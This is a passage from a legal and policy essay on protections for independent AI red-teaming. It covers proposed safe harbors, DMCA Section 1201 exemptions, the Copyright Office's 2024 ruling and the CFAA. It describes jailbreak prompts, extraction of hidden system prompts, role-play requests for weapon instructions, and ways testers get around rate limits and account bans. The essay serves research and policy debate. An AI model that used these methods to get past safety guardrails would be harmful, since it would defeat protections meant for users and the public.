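The paper also describes subtler effects, with researchers choosing milder attacks to avoid trouble or sharing sensitive results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues. The co-authors acknowledged that the sample was skewed because it left out people whom the legal uncertainty had deterred.

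They asked AI companies to make two promises:

| | Legal safe harbor | Technical safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Protects against | Lawsuits and threats of lawsuits | Account suspensions and bans |
| What the company promises | To make no DMCA claim, to treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, and to waive any terms of service that forbid it | To make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, to offer an appeal, and to restore accounts it suspended by mistake |
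| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone; in a dispute, a court | Universities or nonprofits in advance, or an appeals process afterward, ideally with independent review |

Both promises would cover tests for any kind of flaw, including outputs that the company's usage policy bans. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company listed, avoid disrupting them and respect other users' privacy. If they came across someone else's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

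Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of the legal safe harbor was who judges good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company can use that discretion against a tester whose results embarrass it.

Letting a court decide is fairer but only partly solves the problem, because a researcher who fears litigation might still have to go through it to prove that the promise applied. Clearer rules in advance reduce this risk, which is a good reason to spell out the researcher's duties in detail.

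For the technical safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities and nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse by them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A company that refused to share control over access could instead publish its criteria and let researchers appeal.

At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* in April 2024, Longpre said that 350 researchers had signed an open letter supporting broader protection. Morgan Reed, who represented app developers, objected that a company cannot tell an unannounced tester from a malicious hacker, and that blocking both is good security practice. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council replied that the legal exemption his side wanted would not stop companies from suspending anyone. Reed's objection is much stronger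 against a technical safe harbor than against a legal one. Advance approval by a university would answer the objection, but only for researchers who can get that approval.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. At the time, other companies' safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts.

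Longpre and many of the same researchers followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard reports on AI flaws and for disclosure programs with legal protection. HackerOne, which organizes security testing by outside hackers, had argued in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the lack of clear protection might deter independent AI testing. The company has since drawn up a safe harbor for AI research.

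*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbor into the agreements under which evaluators test a developer's systems, so that legal worries do not lead them to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. It would protect evaluators only while they kept to the agreed methods and scope, and it would not help people who test without the developer's permission.

### How the AI debate uses the history

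Longpre and colleagues cite a 2001 news report about SDMI, the group that threatened Felten's team, as an example of earlier legal threats against academics. The main text of their paper does not name Sklyarov or ElcomSoft.

Other writing on AI rarely, if ever, mentions Sklyarov explicitly. Writers usually refer to the laws or to a general history of threats. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early policy report, notes criticism that the DMCA and the CFAA put security researchers at risk. *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) quotes Casey Ellis, a security entrepreneur, as saying that companies had often used the DMCA to "clap-back at security researchers".

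Even Schneier turned to a different law, the CFAA, when he wrote about AI. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), which he wrote with Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, examined how that law might apply to attacks on machine learning systems. They thought fooling a model with altered input was unlikely to be illegal, but copying a model by sending it many queries was riskier because some courts treated a breach of the terms of service as unauthorized access.

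The argument from Sklyarov to AI testers has to be pieced together from the protests of 2001 and more recent writing about AI. Felten's experience is a better precedent for most AI testers than Sklyarov's, because Felten was an academic presenting a paper and the organizations that threatened him could have promised not to.

### Why a company's promise would not have been enough

Adobe's withdrawal of support did not end the prosecution, so a promise by Adobe not to sue would not have stopped it either. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company's safe harbor covers civil but not criminal liability. They ask governments to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, to create their own safe harbors.

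An earlier promise from Adobe might have helped more, because the FBI's investigation began with the company's complaint. A company that has publicly welcomed outside testing would find it awkward to report a tester to the police. But the model wording rules out only "legal action" by the company, which may not include a call to the FBI.

The promise to treat research as authorized could also make it harder to prosecute researchers under the CFAA, which punishes access without authorization. It would have helped ElcomSoft much less against the charges it faced, because none of the DMCA's tests for an illegal tool depends on the approval of the company that made the copy protection.

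Protection from prosecutors has to come from the government. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy for CFAA cases that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but Sklyarov was charged under the DMCA. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argues that AI safety research lacks protection comparable to that for security research. McLaughlin (2024) reported in *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms* that cybersecurity experts wanted the department not to prosecute good-faith hacking of AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to create a safe harbor.

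A law would be more secure than a policy, which a later administration can withdraw. In the recent interviews, Pisaniello and colleagues found that even where legal risks had fallen, researchers were unsure whether the improvement would last, because much of it depended on informal decisions and nonbinding guidance.

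## The argument that the case is a poor guide to the risks AI testers face

ElcomSoft sold a finished program for $99, and all five counts against it concerned that business, not Sklyarov's talk. To convict, prosecutors also had to prove that the company acted for commercial gain, which is rarely true of a professor who publishes a paper on a chatbot's failures. On this view, the case belongs with the later convictions for selling counterfeit satellite cards and game console chips, and researchers are wrong to take it as a warning.

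The law has also changed since 2001. Security researchers now have a triennial exemption from Section 1201 and some protection from prosecution under the CFAA. The Copyright Office has also concluded that the usual ways of testing a chatbot probably do not violate Section 1201.

### The security research exemption and the charging policy

In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who grants exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice, allowed security research on cars and some other devices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Victory for Users* (2015) welcomed the decision, saying it granted much of what the group had asked for. But the exemption required that the research break no other law, so a researcher who violated an unrelated statute could lose the DMCA protection as well. The security company Rapid7 (2021) proposed wording to remove this condition, and the Office adopted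 it in October 2021. The company said the change would probably have failed without the Justice Department's support.

The exemption is still in force. It covers good-faith security research on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists it among those up for renewal, and Specter, a computer scientist, was among the petitioners. On October 28, 2026, the Office announced that its head, the Register of Copyrights, would recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, which opponents had contested. Renewed exemptions will run until October 2030, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

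The Justice Department borrowed the Office's definition of good-faith research for its 2022 policy on CFAA cases. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, such research, according to *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors. The department also says it will not treat a breach of a public website's terms of service as a crime in itself, even if the user created a fictional account.

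The policy was still in the manual in May 2026, but it gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy also has no effect on civil lawsuits under the CFAA.

Both protections depend on the word "security", which is awkward for AI testers. Someone who gets a chatbot to discriminate by race has found a serious fault, but not obviously a security flaw.

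### The 2024 review of AI research

Because of that gap, a petitioner named Weiss used the triennial review that ended in October 2024 to ask for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models and study their biases. Weiss proposed no wording for the rule. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and a company called OpenPolicy supported the request and soon asked that it also cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual images, and AI systems that do not generate content.

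A group of academics, including Longpre, joined them. At the academics' suggestion, the Council replaced "alignment" with "trustworthiness", a broader and more common term. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that the two groups were still clarifying the request with the Office in August, two months before the decision.

They had influential sympathizers. John Lynch, head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, wrote to the Office about the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. In a letter, Senator Mark Warner called research into bias and other harmful outputs "essential to ensuring public safety and equity" (quoted in Cohen, *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*).

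The opponents were the app developers' group ACT, the organizations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners. They argued that the exemption would reach almost any device, because manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players. They thought it premature to make new rules for AI through a copyright proceeding. They also said that the supporters had not identified a digital lock they needed to break. In their view, the real obstacle was the terms of service. Englund, who spoke for Joint Creators II, told the hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

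In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, largely because she agreed with this last objection. She considered only generative AI that companies run as an online service, since nobody had shown that Section 1201 hindered tests of models on a researcher's own computer. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But an exemption would help only if Section 1201 was what hindered the research, so she examined the obstacles that testers had described.

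Many services require an account. A password check is a clear example of an access control, and a tester who hacked one might well violate Section 1201. But the testers described opening new accounts after a ban or borrowing a colleague's. Most district courts have held that a person who enters a valid password does not circumvent an access control, even without permission to use the password.

Rate limits cap how many queries a user can send in a given time. Under the statute, an access control must require the user to supply information or apply some process to gain access, whereas a rate limit only requires the user to wait. Testers usually deal with rate limits by programming longer and longer pauses between queries, a method OpenAI explains in its documentation. They can also switch internet addresses, and Perlmutter doubted that this was circumvention either, though she had little evidence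 about it.

Guardrails that steer a model away from harmful answers are the most important obstacle for red teaming. Companies filter prompts and outputs, add hidden instructions (a system prompt), and train the model to refuse. Perlmutter found that none of these measures controls access to a work, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts still gets through. She added that a jailbreak prompt does not disable or bypass a guardrail, since the system appears to process it like any other prompt.

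Perlmutter's second point is weaker than her first. The statutory definition of circumvention includes "avoid", and a tester who words a request so that a filter misses it avoids the filter in the ordinary sense. She conceded that such prompts may avoid the intent of the safeguards. A court that treated the filter as an access control might therefore disagree with her and find that the prompt circumvented it.

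She also found no example of anyone dropping a project because of Section 1201. One group had limited its jailbreak tests on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, to keep its account, but did not mention legal risk. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and finished the project. Deterred research is hard to document, but 350 people had signed the supporters' open letter, and the supporters could probably have found an example among so many researchers if deterrence were common.

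The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the Office, supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits. But it thought that a tester who uses a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt, which the model is trained not to reveal, circumvents an access control. NTIA also gave more weight to researchers' statements that they feared Section 1201. It pointed out that breaking a contract can carry a lower penalty than violating the statute, so the statute still matters even when a test already breaches the terms of service.

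The Librarian followed the Register's recommendation and granted no exemption. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Perlmutter had worried that an exemption would do harm by implying that testing outside its terms was illegal. HackerOne said the ruling had reduced the legal risk for independent researchers but fell short of the protection it wanted.

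For a tester who only writes prompts, the reasoning is more useful than many exemptions because it has no conditions about permission or lawful acquisition. It is also less secure than an exemption, because Perlmutter wrote that a violation was "unlikely" on the evidence she had, and a court could decide otherwise.

She invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that Section 1201 was holding them back. The Office has begun its next review and grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions, along with the contested medical one, into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Anyone arguing for AI research would have to supply the evidence that was missing in 2024, preferably an example of a tester who gave up a specific project because of Section 1201.

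### Two invented cases

Two hypothetical cases make it easier to judge how far the ElcomSoft precedent reaches. In the first, a researcher with an ordinary account hides a request for weapon-making instructions in a role-play, gets a chatbot to answer it, and publishes a paper about it. In the second, a company ships an AI model in encrypted files inside its app, and a developer sells a program that removes the encryption so that the program's buyers can run the model anywhere.

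| | Prompting a chatbot | Selling the decryption program | ElcomSoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bypass a measure that protects a copyrighted work? | Probably not, in the Register's view | Yes, if the files contain a copyrighted work | Yes |
| Act or trafficking? | At most an act | Trafficking | Trafficking |
| Willful? | Very hard to prove | Depends on what the seller knew about the law | Not proved to the jury |
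| Commercial gain? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

A prosecutor would have great difficulty convicting the researcher. Even if a court rejected the Register's view of jailbreak prompts, the government would have to show that the researcher knew the prompts were illegal, after the Copyright Office had published a long explanation of why they probably are not. The most likely exception is a prompt that extracts the system prompt, on which two government agencies disagree. The researcher could also have a financial motive, since many people test AI systems for a living, but that alone is not a crime.

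A developer who sells a program for decrypting AI model files is in much the same position as ElcomSoft, because the statute lists decrypting an encrypted work as an example of circumvention. The developer could argue that the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are not a copyrighted work, and Perlmutter noted that nobody had conclusively settled whether models qualify. But the files might also contain ordinary software, which copyright does protect. Arguing that customers wanted the program for lawful research would not help if the court followed Whyte's ruling that the law bans all circumvention tools.

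It also wouldn't matter much if the developer were a doctoral student who had written the program for a dissertation, as Sklyarov partly had. The two cases differ in what each person did, so the labels "researcher" and "seller" are a poor guide to who is safe.

### Sharing tools

Triennial exemptions still do not cover trafficking, as the U.S. Copyright Office confirmed in its June 2026 call for petitions. The security research exemption would therefore not have helped ElcomSoft even if it had existed in 2001. This gives those who see the ElcomSoft case as a warning a good reply to the claim that the law now makes room for researchers.

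Suppose a researcher buys the app from the second example and decrypts the model on her own phone. The exemption probably protects her if she is looking for a security flaw, but it may not if she is looking for racial bias. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that Section 1201 likely still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security.

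She may then want to put her decryption program online so that others can check her results. Publishing it is trafficking, even if the exemption covered everything she did on her own phone. Giving the program away is probably not a crime, but the company can still sue her. If she founds a testing company and sells the program, she also meets the condition of commercial gain. A public release also goes well beyond the sharing with collaborators that the encryption research exemption allows.

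This reply matters less for tools that only send prompts. If a jailbreak prompt does not circumvent anything, a program that writes and sends thousands of them is not a circumvention tool. The legal risk falls on people who share tools for breaking encryption or getting past a login.

Even the protection for acts has to be requested again every three years. In the 2023–24 review, dozens of organizations spent thousands of hours on their requests, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests*.

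### Contracts, account bans and the CFAA

Contracts and the CFAA are probably a bigger legal worry than the DMCA for people who test chatbots online, as for the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed.

Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that courts might refuse to enforce many of AI companies' terms of use. A license normally gives permission to use something the licensor owns, but Lemley and Henderson think that copyright does not protect most model weights and outputs. Without a copyright, a company would have to rely on contract law alone, and federal copyright law can override contract claims that would create similar rights. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended accounts for violations of the terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

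Their argument is strongest against terms that restrict what people do with a model's outputs or with weights they have downloaded. A rule against jailbreaking a chatbot also covers how customers use the company's own computers, so a court could more easily enforce it as an ordinary condition of service.

A company can close a tester's account without going to court. Boucher, an online safety researcher whom an AI service had banned over this kind of testing, urged the Copyright Office to grant the exemption, but it would not have restored the account. The Register's analysis is hard to dispute on this point, because the company decides whom it serves regardless of what Section 1201 allows.

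A ban also matters under the CFAA, because the Justice Department considers any further access unauthorized once a company has expressly revoked a person's permission. The department gives the example of a clear cease-and-desist letter, and an unambiguous ban notice might well have the same effect. A banned tester who opens a new account is therefore probably safe under Section 1201 but at some risk under the CFAA. The department's policy on good-faith research might still protect the tester from prosecution, but only if the tester was looking for a security flaw.

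For most chatbot testers, the most likely penalty is losing their account. The CFAA is a more serious danger for those who keep testing after a clear order to stop. Section 1201 remains a real risk for people who break encryption on a model's files, and especially for those who distribute tools for doing so.

Perlmutter suggested that the U.S. Congress might want to act on AI research. One bill before it would set up a federal center for AI standards and a program to support AI testbeds, facilities for trying out systems under controlled conditions. Testbeds could make authorized testing easier, but they would not by themselves protect someone who tests a commercial chatbot against the company's wishes.
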